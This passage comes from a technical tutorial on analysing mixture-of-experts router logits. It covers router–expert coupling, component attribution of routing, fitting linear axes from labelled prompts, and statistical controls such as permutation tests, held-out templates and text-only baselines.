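|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | +0.28 |

Ahrac and colleagues also tested whether experts use the direction of their router row. At one OLMoE layer at a time, they removed that direction from the inputs to the selected experts while keeping the selection and gate weights fixed. For comparison, they removed each of 32 perpendicular directions separately. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction increased the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase for the perpendicular directions. Of the 33 directions, the router's increased the loss most at only one layer, but it ranked among the top five at 14. A step along a router row can therefore change both which experts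 run and what they compute.

A load-balancing loss depends on the softmax probabilities of all experts, so it gives every router row a gradient along every token's hidden state, including tokens that the row's expert never processed. Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models, one with the loss and one that balanced its experts by adjusting biases. The average cosine similarity between router rows at the three layers measured was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, compared with 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with biases. The first model also had a router z-loss, which penalizes large logits, so the balancing loss may not account for the whole difference.

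The conclusion that the balancing loss breaks the coupling between routers and experts seems too strong. Cosine similarity between router rows includes the component that all rows share, which has no effect on which experts are selected. The rows (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) have −1, yet both pairs rank the two experts identically for every token. Rows with a large common component along μ would also satisfy Proposition 2, because μ would raise all their logits about equally. OLMoE was trained with a balancing loss, yet it shows the most consistent coupling of the three models in the table.

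The same paper's strongest evidence that routers group similar hidden states comes from a router with no learned weights. For each expert, it keeps a running average of the hidden states sent there. It sends new tokens to the experts whose averages point in the most similar directions, with a bias to balance the load across experts. A model trained with this router had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.40 on its training text, compared with 15.01 for a learned router balanced by biases. The gap was largest for rare words and for tokens near the boundary between experts. Simple clustering can therefore come close to a learned router's perplexity, at least in a small model whose experts trained alongside it, but this does not prove that learned routers work the same way.

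### Which components write the signal

Before normalisation, the hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) and the output of every attention and mixture-of-experts layer so far. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this to split each logit into sub-scores, one per component. They divide every component by the root mean square of the whole sum, so the sub-scores add up exactly to the logit.

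Suppose, leaving out normalisation, that the toy token (3, 1, 5) is the sum of three components:

| Component | Vector | Sub-scores for experts 1, 2, 3 | Variance across experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (1, 1, 0) | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Attention | (0, 0, 5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Earlier expert | (2, 0, 0) | 4, 0, 2 | 2.67 |
| Sum | (3, 1, 5) | 6, 2, 4 | 2.67 |

Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by the variance of its sub-scores across experts. A component that adds the same amount to every logit, as the embedding does here, has zero variance and cannot change the ranking. Attention has the longest of the three component vectors, but it also has no influence because it points in a blind direction.

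The method was applied to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, using the first 32 tokens of web texts. The token embedding strongly influenced routing in the first two mixture-of-experts layers, but its influence then fell quickly. In OLMoE, the embedding's sub-scores grouped tokens largely by part of speech. Attention had the most influence at the bottom of the network and on nearby routers. Beyond the first few layers, the outputs of earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually had more influence than attention.

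A few experts influenced routing many layers later. In OLMoE, most of this long-range influence came from expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4, counting layers from 0. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 had the most influence on all later layers. Li and colleagues set the sub-scores of each layer-1 expert in OLMoE to zero in turn. Doing this to expert 9 changed the ranking of the top experts at layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than doing it to any other expert. Variance predicted these changes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. Setting expert 9's output to zero also eliminated the long-range influence of layer 4, which suggests that experts 9 and 14 work as a pair.

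A component can strongly influence routing without helping to separate inputs. The variance is measured across experts for one token, so a component that gives every token the same uneven sub-scores has a large variance but does not help to tell inputs apart. Sub-scores from different components can also cancel. For a routing axis, it is more useful to compute each component's contribution to the score on that axis and compare its average between the two groups. These differences add up to the total gap between the groups, so they show whether the gap comes from the words themselves, from attention or from a particular earlier expert.

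### Do routers follow the largest coordinates?

Router weights tend to be largest on the hidden state's largest coordinates, so Ye and colleagues describe routers as amplifying what is already large. The gradients above may explain why, since an update proportional to *h* is largest where *h* is largest, although AdamW's rescaling weakens this effect.

Ye and colleagues' probes on the largest 2% of coordinates predicted the top-ranked expert with 31% to 78% accuracy across all six models and the layers they list, compared with 1% to 6% for random coordinates. They call the subspace of these large coordinates "causally sufficient" to drive routing, but a probe's accuracy cannot establish that. The probes could succeed because the large coordinates are correlated with others that the router uses, just as their probes on the blind component succeeded through correlation alone.

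A causal test would remove the other coordinates and rerun the router on what remains. Wang and colleagues did something similar with principal directions rather than coordinates, using 50,000 tokens of mathematical text at the tenth layer of each model tested. When they kept only the leading directions, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same. But even with 1,200 of 2,048 directions left, the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Directions in which hidden states are small therefore help determine the lower-ranked experts. Counts of all selected experts include these lower-ranked choices, but a probe for the top-ranked expert does not.

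### Where routing does not follow content

Wang and colleagues report three results showing that texts about the same thing do not necessarily use the same experts, even if hidden states determine routing.

One study ran solutions written by 60 models to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, it listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of expert use. It measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one writer. Two solutions to the same problem by the same writer overlapped far more. So the choice of writer affected expert use about as much as the choice of problem. If one model wrote all the honest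 answers used to find an axis and another wrote all the deceptive ones, the axis may therefore separate the writers. Routing may still carry information about the problem that this measure misses, because the overlap ignores how often each listed expert ran.

Routing on a prompt may also be a poor guide to routing on the answer. In the instruction-tuned model Ling-mini, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of paired request: different concepts explained in the same style, one concept explained in plain or mathematical language, and competition problems solved in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. As it wrote its answers, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, with no indication in the prompt of which would happen. This is a small test on one model, and high overall similarity can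 hide small but consistent differences, since Avinash's classifier could distinguish categories of prompt by their expert use. Even so, an axis found on prompts needs a separate check on answers.

Third, in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, selected by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose much more once the text included answers. Expert use for the question and the passage also diverged as the model reasoned.

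The proposed explanation for the near-identical routing in gpt-oss's late layers is that these layers prepare the next output, and gpt-oss begins its reasoning in much the same way whatever the prompt. Consistent with this, removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message starts and ends, weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, an instruction-tuned model without a reasoning phase, did not show a comparable one. In models without the effect, repeating the input up to 12 times made expert use for unrelated texts converge, which is expected if repetition strengthens a shared direction. The near-identical routing is therefore not a general property of deep layers. Still, searching for axes in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b using only prompts could miss differences that appear once the model answers.

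In all of these cases, routing depends on the hidden state, whether that reflects the topic, the writer or the words the model is about to produce. Since *g* = *Wh*, two groups with different average logits must also have different average hidden states. A separation in routing may therefore only reflect one that earlier layers created. Almost any matrix would preserve part of a large difference between hidden states, so a claim that the router itself is especially sensitive to a distinction needs a comparison with random projections.

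## Finding an axis from labelled prompts

When a researcher already knows which prompts belong to which group, such as French or English, finding an axis means choosing weights that give the two groups different scores. With router logits, the procedure is:

1. Write prompts in pairs that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Set some pairs aside for testing, and keep both members of a pair on the same side of the split.
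2. Run each prompt through the model and record the logits *g* at the chosen layers and token positions.
3. Centre each token's logits by subtracting their average over the *E* experts.
4. Average the centred logits over the chosen tokens, so that each prompt has one vector *x* of *E* numbers per layer.
5. Fit a list of weights *w* to the training prompts, and set a threshold halfway between the two groups' mean scores.
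6. Score each held-out prompt with *s* = *w*·*x*, and count how many fall on the correct side of the threshold.

A second measure of success is the separation *d′*, which is the gap between the groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within groups. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on a threshold.

Pairing matters because prompts differ in many ways besides their label. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing on harmful and benign requests using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was about 0.10 for pairs matched in topic and structure, and about 0.23 for random pairs. If the harmful and benign requests covered different topics, much of any axis between them could reflect topic rather than harmfulness.

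Labels can also apply to parts of a text. For *Routes of Reasoning*, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 330 mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 assigned each of the 78,955 segments of Qwen's reasoning one of six roles, such as planning, execution or reflection. The data was split by problem, with 219 problems for training, 49 for development choices and 62 for testing, so all segments from a problem are in the same set. The fit gives each of the six labels its own list of weights, and subtracting one label's list from another's gives the axis between the two labels.

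### Which tokens, layers and values to use

In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole prompt. In a chat model, this token is usually a fixed marker, so its identity doesn't vary between prompts. Averaging over all the tokens reduces the noise from single tokens but brings back differences in vocabulary, and the averages are noisier for short prompts. In *Routes of Reasoning*, the two methods performed about equally well at classifying segments from the logits at layer 12 (counting from 0), with a macro-F1 of 0.702 for the last token and 0.708 for the mean. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives all six labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Classifying each token separately and taking a majority vote gave only 0.608, so it is better to average the logits first.

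An axis fitted to prompt tokens can score an input before the model answers, but routing on the prompt may not resemble routing on the answer, as Wang and colleagues found in Ling-mini. To study answers, a researcher can let the model write them or run prewritten ones through it. Prewritten answers let the researcher control the wording, but the model might never have written them itself. If prompt and answer tokens are mixed, the result depends on the relative lengths of the prompt and answer. Avinash recorded both the prompt and 32 generated tokens, and the definition of the usage vector does not separate them.

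*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) scores each generated token with logistic regression and four other types of classifier. The inputs include measures of routing, expert usage, attention and hidden states, so the accuracy of a classifier that combines them does not show how much of the signal comes from routing.

Using more layers gives the fit more information and more weights to estimate. *Routes of Reasoning* compared one router layer with nine neighbouring ones, and both with the residual stream, the model's running state at the start of a layer:

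| Input | Numbers per token | Macro-F1, single tokens | Macro-F1, segment means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, layer 12 | 128 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| Logits, layers 8–16 | 1,152 | 0.659 | 0.731 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 | 0.743 |
| Residual stream, layers 8–16, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 | 0.736 |

A window of nine router layers matched the residual stream on single tokens and came close on segments, while a single router layer fell about five points short on single tokens. Widening the window to as many as 15 layers did not improve the single-token score. The study chose layer 12 using the development problems, because picking the best of 48 layers by test score would inflate the result.

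Zhang and colleagues instead choose the layers where the two groups' mean hidden states have the lowest cosine similarity. This is quick, but it ignores the spread within each group. A large component shared by all hidden states can push the similarity close to 1 even at layers where the groups separate well.

Logits retain information that is lost when only the selected experts are recorded. *RouteVerify* (2026) tested this by training logistic classifiers to distinguish correct from erroneous reasoning steps in six models. The residual stream and the router's input generally separated the steps best, followed by the logits and then by the gate weights of the selected experts. Averaging selections over many tokens may recover some of the lost information. In *Routes of Reasoning*, selection rates from four layers gave a macro-F1 of 0.701 on held-out segments from the dataset used for training.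 This was close to the 0.708 for mean logits at layer 12, but the two tests used different data and different numbers of layers.

### Difference of means and the linear discriminant

The simplest fit uses the difference between the groups' average vectors as the weights:

*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₂

This is the best linear axis if the data within each group vary equally in all directions. If some coordinates are much noisier than others, it gives the noisy ones too much weight.

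Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by using the pooled covariance matrix *S*. The diagonal of *S* contains each coordinate's variance within the groups, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The weights are

*w* = *S*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)

If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other axis gives a larger *d′*.

Suppose two coordinates vary independently within each group, with variances of 1 and 16, and the group means differ by (1, 2). The difference of means uses the weights (1, 2), so the groups' mean scores differ by 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. The variance of the scores within each group is 1²×1 + 2²×16 = 65, a standard deviation of 8.06, which gives *d′* = 5/8.06 = 0.62. The discriminant divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, giving the weights (1, 0.125).

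| Axis | Weights | Gap in scores | Standard deviation | *d′* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 2) | 5 | 8.06 | 0.62 | 62% |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Linear discriminant | (1, 0.125) | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 71% |

The accuracies assume normal distributions, equal group sizes and a threshold halfway between the means. The difference of means is less accurate than an axis that ignores the second coordinate. The discriminant gives that coordinate a small weight.

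Centred logits add up to zero, so each one follows from the others, and *S* has no inverse, which fitting the discriminant requires. Dropping any one expert's coordinate before fitting solves this. So does using the pseudoinverse, which inverts *S* only along directions in which the data vary, or replacing the logits with the *E* − 1 control coordinates of Labzin and colleagues. With enough prompts, all three methods give the same scores up to a constant factor, because the discriminant does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

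The difference of means does depend on which expert is dropped. If the two coordinates in the example are the centred logits of experts 1 and 2 in a three-expert router, expert 3's centred logit is minus their sum, and the mean difference over all three is (1, 2, −3). Using this as the axis gives *d′* = 0.69, compared with 0.62 when expert 3 is dropped. Keeping all *E* coordinates is therefore better for a difference of means, because it avoids this choice.

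The number of prompts matters more for the discriminant than for the difference of means, because *S* has far more entries to estimate. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, centred logits at one layer vary in up to 127 directions, so *S* needs at least 129 prompts to cover them all. Even slightly above that number, the estimate makes some directions look much less variable than they are, and the inverse then gives them very large weights. Adding a constant *ρ* to the diagonal before inverting limits this:

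*w* = (*S* + *ρI*)⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)

A small *ρ* gives nearly the ordinary discriminant, while a very large one gives nearly the direction of the difference of means.

Zhang and colleagues use both the difference of means and this regularised discriminant on the hidden states that enter the router. Applying the same formulas to centred logits extends them to a different space.

### Regularised logistic regression

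Logistic regression is the more common choice in studies that classify inputs from routing. It models the probability that a prompt belongs to the first group as the sigmoid of *w*·*x* + *b*, where *b* is a constant. With labels *y*ᵢ of +1 and −1, the fit minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*))) + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The first term is small when prompts fall well on the correct side of the boundary. The second penalises large weights, and a larger *λ* makes the penalty stronger. The method assumes that the log-odds of belonging to the first group change linearly with *x*, but it does not require normal distributions or equal covariances. It also works when the covariance is singular, because the penalty selects one solution from the many that would give the same scores.

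Without a penalty, the weights can grow without limit whenever some axis separates the training prompts perfectly. Avinash had 80 prompts and trained on 64 at a time, with 1,024 coordinates. With so many more coordinates than prompts, some axis can almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only accuracy on held-out prompts is informative. Each test fold had 16 prompts, so a single mistake lowered its accuracy by 6.25 percentage points, which helps explain the standard deviation of 6.1 points between folds.

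The penalty discourages using coordinates with small values, so Avinash, *Routes of Reasoning* and *RouteVerify* standardise each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using only the training data. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* standardises most inputs but leaves expert-usage ratios unscaled, so a penalised fit would tend to underuse rarely selected experts.

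### Comparing how often experts run

Many routing studies do not fit a classifier at all and simply compare how often each expert runs in the two groups. The SteerMoE method, which Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, introduced, starts from paired prompts. For every expert *i* at a given layer, it counts the tokens *A*ᵢ that the router sends there and divides by the total number of tokens *N* in that group. Each expert's score is its risk difference:

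Δᵢ = *A*ᵢ⁽¹⁾/*N*⁽¹⁾ − *A*ᵢ⁽²⁾/*N*⁽²⁾

If an expert runs for 30% of tokens in the first group and 20% in the second, its score Δ is 0.1. The method ranks experts by the size of Δ, and the sign shows in which group the expert runs more often.

In one of their sets of pairs, the first prompt contains a passage from Wikipedia followed by a question about it, and the second contains only the question. They compare expert use only on the question's tokens, which are identical in both prompts. This removes differences in wording, so any difference in routing must come from the context. It may still reflect the question's later position, or the presence of any preceding text, rather than specifically the use of the passage to answer. Adding an unrelated passage of the same length before the question in the second prompt would help separate these explanations.

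The list of Δ values is an axis in usage space. Each value is a difference between two means of 0-or-1 selection records. Every token counts equally, so longer prompts have more influence. Δ also ignores differences in noise between experts. An expert whose use rises from 1% to 5% has the same Δ as one whose use rises from 50% to 54%, but the first separates individual tokens about three times as well, with a *d′* of 0.24 compared with 0.08.

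*Routes of Reasoning* scores an expert by its rate for one type of reasoning minus its rate over the whole dataset. If that type makes up a fraction *π* of the tokens, the score equals (1 − *π*) times the difference between the expert's rate for that type and its rate for all other tokens. Both measures rank experts in the same order within a type, but the paper's score shrinks the difference more for common types.

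*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* divides an expert's selection rate for one language by the sum of its rates over all languages, and labels the expert exclusive to that language if this ratio exceeds a threshold. With two languages, rates of 5% and 1% give 0.83, while rates of 54% and 50%, also four points apart, give 0.52. An expert that is rarely selected could also have a high ratio, so the method considers only experts among the most frequently selected for at least one language.

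### Ranking experts on a fitted axis

A fitted logit axis has a weight for every expert, but the largest weights don't necessarily belong to the most important experts. One reason is that the logits are centred, so adding the same number to every weight leaves all scores unchanged. In the three-expert example, dropping expert 3 gives the discriminant weights (1, 0.125, 0), which make expert 3 look irrelevant. Subtracting their average gives (0.625, −0.25, −0.375), which produces exactly the same scores. Weights should therefore sum to zero before anyone ranks them, as the pseudoinverse ensures.

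The next choice is what to rank by. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its logit accounts for differences in scale. Multiplying it by the difference in group means shows how much each expert contributes to the gap in scores:

| Expert | Difference in means | Weight | Weight × standard deviation | Weight × difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
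| 2 | 2 | −0.25 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.375 | −1.55 | 1.13 |

Expert 1 ranks first by weight but last when the ranking accounts for standard deviation. Expert 2 has a negative weight, even though its logit is higher in the first group, because the weight helps cancel noise that experts 2 and 3 share. Its weight therefore does not show which group has the higher logit.

The zero-sum constraint has a much smaller effect with 128 experts, but logits can also be correlated because router rows point in similar directions. For example, if two logits have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and both means differ by 1 between the groups, the discriminant weights are both 0.51. If the second difference is 0.9 instead, the weights become 1.49 and −0.51. With 50 prompts per group, each measured difference has a standard error of 0.2, so a change of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. The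 separation is *d′* = 1.01 in both cases, so an axis can separate groups reliably even when its individual weights are unreliable.

A stronger penalty on the weights spreads them more evenly over correlated experts and makes them more stable. Refitting the axis on random subsets of the prompts shows which experts keep their rank. Reporting each expert's difference in means also helps, because that difference does not depend on the other experts in the fit.

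Selection-rate rankings avoid the instability caused by correlations because they score each expert separately. *Routes of Reasoning* checked the rankings' stability by listing the top ten experts for each type of reasoning at layer 12 in six datasets. Lists for the same type from two datasets shared about seven experts on average, compared with about three when the labels were shuffled within each text. The study selected layer 12 because its profiles agreed best, so the overlap at a typical layer may be lower.

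### Activation and gradient scores

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared two scores for Mixtral's experts, using ten benign and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, 256 in total, and each layer selects two per token. The activation score is an expert's share of all selections at its layer, which does not show how much selecting that expert affects the output. The gradient score is the absolute gradient of the prediction loss, averaged over the weights in the expert's router row, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that row.

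The gradient score appeared much more concentrated than the activation score, though part of the difference follows from how the two are defined. On average, covering 80% of the total gradient score took 52 combinations for benign prompts and 58 for harmful ones, compared with 151 and 154 for activation scores. Activation scores add up to 1 at every layer, and no expert can exceed 0.5 because each token is routed to two different experts. Covering 80% of the total over 32 layers therefore takes at least 52 combinations, however concentrated routing is, while gradient scores have no such minimum.

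The gradient score also has a peculiarity in models like Mixtral, which apply softmax only to the two selected logits. If the gate weights are *p* and 1 − *p*, the gradients of the loss with respect to the two logits are

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) and *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*₂ − *a*₁)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rates at which the loss changes as each expert's output gets more weight. The two gradients have equal size and opposite signs, so the score for a single token cannot show which expert matters more. The gradients also shrink as the gate weights become more unequal, because *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 for an even split to about 0.05 for a 95/5 split. An expert that supplies almost all of the output can therefore have a small gradient score, and unselected experts score zero.

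Benign and harmful prompts shared eight of their ten highest-scoring combinations by gradient, but only three by activation. All eight are in the last four layers, where gradients were much larger for both groups, so the overlap may be due more to depth than to the prompts. Ranking experts within each layer would remove this effect.

Siddiky also labelled an expert as favouring one group if the difference in its scores exceeded a threshold, and found 40 such experts by activation (threshold 0.05) and 11 by gradient (threshold 0.0001). Siddiky chose both thresholds after inspecting the same scores, so the counts cannot show which measure separates the groups better. Neither score measures an expert's part in a particular axis. The gradient score uses the loss from predicting the text, which has no direct connection to the labels, whereas the gradient of an axis score with respect to an expert's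 logit is that expert's weight.

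## Testing whether a separation is real

A fitting method will return an axis for any two groups of prompts, even if the groups do not differ, and that axis will often separate the prompts used to fit it. Testing the axis on new prompts exposes this error. But an axis can also separate new prompts for reasons that have little to do with the router or the intended label, and ruling out those reasons requires other controls.

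### An axis fitted to noise

Suppose each of two groups has 10 prompts, and each prompt's vector is pure noise, with 128 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. (Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 logits per layer.) Averaging 10 prompts reduces the variance of each coordinate to 1/10, so the difference between the two group means has a variance of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2 per coordinate. Its squared length is therefore 128 × 0.2 = 25.6 on average, and its length is about

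√(2 × 128/10) = 5.1

The difference-of-means axis points along this vector. When the axis is scaled to length 1, the gap between the groups' mean scores is 5.1 and the standard deviation within each group is about 1. On the fitted prompts, *d′* is therefore about 5.1, and a threshold halfway between the means classifies about 99% of them correctly. New prompts have an average score of 0 in both groups, so the expected gap is zero and the accuracy is 50%.

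With *p* coordinates and *n* prompts per group, the false separation is about √(2*p*/*n*):

| Coordinates | Prompts per group | False *d′* on fitted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 128 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 6,144 (all layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 100 | 11.1 |

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) demonstrated the effect in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* with two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional noise. A linear classifier found a direction along which the samples looked clearly separate, but it did equally well after they shuffled the labels.

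Real logits are correlated, which reduces the false separation for a difference of means. If all the variance were spread evenly over only 10 directions, the value in the first row of the table would fall from 5.1 to about 1.4. Correlation does not reduce the false separation for the linear discriminant in the same way, because the discriminant rescales directions by their variance.

With few enough prompts, perfect separation is guaranteed. In *p* coordinates, a linear axis with a threshold has *p* + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can give any chosen scores to *p* + 1 points in general position, meaning that no point is redundant (as one would be if three points lay on a line). With 128 coordinates, some axis therefore separates 129 such prompts under any labelling, and even with 258 prompts, half of all possible labellings are separable.

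Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that *n* points with at least *n* − 1 coordinates can be projected onto a plane in almost any arrangement. A scatter plot in which French and English prompts form neat clusters is therefore weak evidence of a real separation if someone used the labels to choose the projection. Pires and Branco recommend repeating the whole analysis on artificial data of the same size, with similar means and variances.

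### A real difference seen through a random projection

Now suppose that the hidden states of two groups really differ, with *d′* = 8 along the best axis in 2,048 dimensions, and that a random projection onto 127 dimensions replaces the router. This is the size of the control subspace in Qwen3-30B-A3B. On average, the projection keeps 127/2,048 of the squared length of the difference between the means, or about √(127/2,048) ≈ 0.25 of its length. If the noise is isotropic (equally large in every direction), *d′* falls from 8 to about 2. A threshold halfway between the means is then about one standard deviation from each, which gives about 84% accuracy.

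This accuracy holds for new prompts too, since the difference is real. But the projection is chosen without using the label, so 84% accuracy from a router's logits would not show that the router is especially sensitive to the distinction. Under these assumptions, most random projections give a *d′* between 1.8 and 2.2, so the router's *d′* would have to be above that range to suggest special sensitivity.

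Real activations are not isotropic, and this can change the result a lot. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, give the squared separation after projection as

δᵀ*Q*(*Q*ᵀ*SQ*)⁻¹*Q*ᵀδ

where δ is the difference between the means, *S* is the covariance within groups and *Q* is the random matrix. The table applies this formula to a difference along one direction, whose variance is lower than, equal to or higher than the variance in every other direction. In each case, *d′* is 8 before projection.

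| Variance along the difference, relative to other directions | *d′* after projection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 63% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 99.99% |

A random projection keeps almost all of the separation if the groups differ along a high-variance direction, because it shrinks the signal and the dominant noise together. The factor of 0.25 therefore cannot replace a control measured by applying random projections to the recorded hidden states.

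### Which prompts to hold out

Random splits often put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets, so high test accuracy can be misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but dropped sharply on new datasets, in one case from 99.4% to 0.5% for Llama-3.1-70B.

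The 0.5% accuracy comes from a test set with only harmful requests, so the classifier labeled nearly all of them harmless. Accuracy on such a set depends heavily on the threshold, and the axis might still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. Scoring a test set with both groups by *d′* would show whether the threshold was misplaced or the axis was useless.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, the same team kept the structure of the harmful requests but replaced their content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers also paraphrased the requests to change their structure, accuracy rose to 83–100%. Individual words also affected the classifiers, which labelled 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

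A train/test split should keep all prompts from one template on the same side. Prompts on one topic should also stay together, either in the same split or in a separate one. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly holds out whole groups of texts from the same source. Principal components should be computed from the training prompts alone, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), and so should the values used for standardising.

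### Repeating the search with shuffled labels

A permutation test measures how much separation the method finds when the labels carry no information. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, refits the axis and measures the separation. Wei and colleagues stress the refitting. Without it, the test would not account for the axis having been chosen to fit the original labels.

The test must also repeat every other choice that depended on the labels. Suppose a study tests each of 48 layers on 16 held-out prompts, eight from each group, and no layer truly separates the groups. Any one layer has a 3.8% chance of scoring at least 12 out of 16. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would score that high is 85%. The layers of a real model are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but reporting the best layer still exaggerates the result. After each shuffle, the test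 should therefore search all the layers, token positions and penalty strengths again and record the best result. The study's best result with the real labels should exceed nearly all of these.

The same problem is worse for single experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 combinations of layer and expert, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 307 false positives on average. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.000008. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that the smallest possible p-value with *B* shuffles is 1/(*B* + 1). A separate permutation test for each expert would therefore need almost 123,000 shuffles to reach this threshold. Comparing the best observed expert with the best expert in each shuffle accounts for the search across all experts, and 19 shuffles are enough to reach the 5% level, though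 more give a steadier estimate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain-scan study that found responses to human emotions in a dead fish when the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, using random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Without the correction, several combinations of layer and principal component correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive.

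How to shuffle the labels depends on the design. With matched pairs, one randomly swaps the two labels within each pair. If a model has answered every problem several times, shuffling labels only among answers to the same problem keeps differences between problems out of the test. If each template appears with only one label, all of its prompts must change labels together, so the number of templates limits how small the p-value can be. With four templates per label, there are only 70 arrangements, and the p-value can't be below about 0.014, however many prompts each template has. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) shuffles whole sentences, with 1,000 permutations per layer. This keeps the tokens of a sentence together, but a claim about the best layer would still need a correction for the number of layers.

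A significant result can also come from a difference in spread rather than in means. Wei and colleagues compared two groups with equal means, one of which had more extreme values. A permutation test on the raw gap between the means was not significant, but a test on the gap divided by its standard error was. Since *d′* also divides by the spread, *d′* on fitted prompts could be significant for the same reason. Measuring it on held-out prompts avoids this, because a difference in spread alone produces no gap there on average.

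### What else separates the groups equally well?

Even a significant separation on new templates may not depend on the router. A matched-rank control tests this by repeating the analysis with random subspaces that have as many dimensions as the router's control subspace, and then with the same number of principal components. Labzin and colleagues use both controls when they study routing across layers. If the router's subspace separates the groups better than random subspaces but no better than the principal components, the separation may simply come from directions along which hidden states vary a lot.

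The next comparison is with the full hidden state, which shows how much of the available separation the router preserves. A *d′* of 2 in the logits is most of the available separation if the hidden state gives 2.2, but only a quarter of it if the hidden state gives 8.

A text-only classifier tests whether the words alone are enough. *Represented but misread* uses four baselines of this kind:

- short sequences of characters
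- single words and word pairs
- 14 surface statistics, such as text length and punctuation
- the average of the token embeddings before any layer processes them

Wang, Wei and colleagues studied harmful requests and found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy, close to the results from hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats two baselines, a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. It reports the probe's peak score minus the score of the stronger baseline. If that peak is the best of several layers, the comparison favours the probe unless each baseline is also the best of several versions.

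An axis may track more than vocabulary even if a text classifier separates the prompts equally well. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so a good text classifier could find the same information in a different way. Prompts on which the axis and the classifier should disagree, such as harmless questions with alarming words, are more informative than a small difference in average accuracy.

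Avinash compared expert usage in OLMoE with two baselines, one that shuffled the expert assignments within each layer and one that simulated evenly balanced random routing. The average similarity was 0.84 between prompts from the same category and 0.62 between prompts from different categories, and the balanced baseline fell between these values. This is good evidence that routing is not random. But the four categories use different words, and the study did not include a text-only classifier for comparison, so the high accuracy it reports could largely reflect vocabulary.

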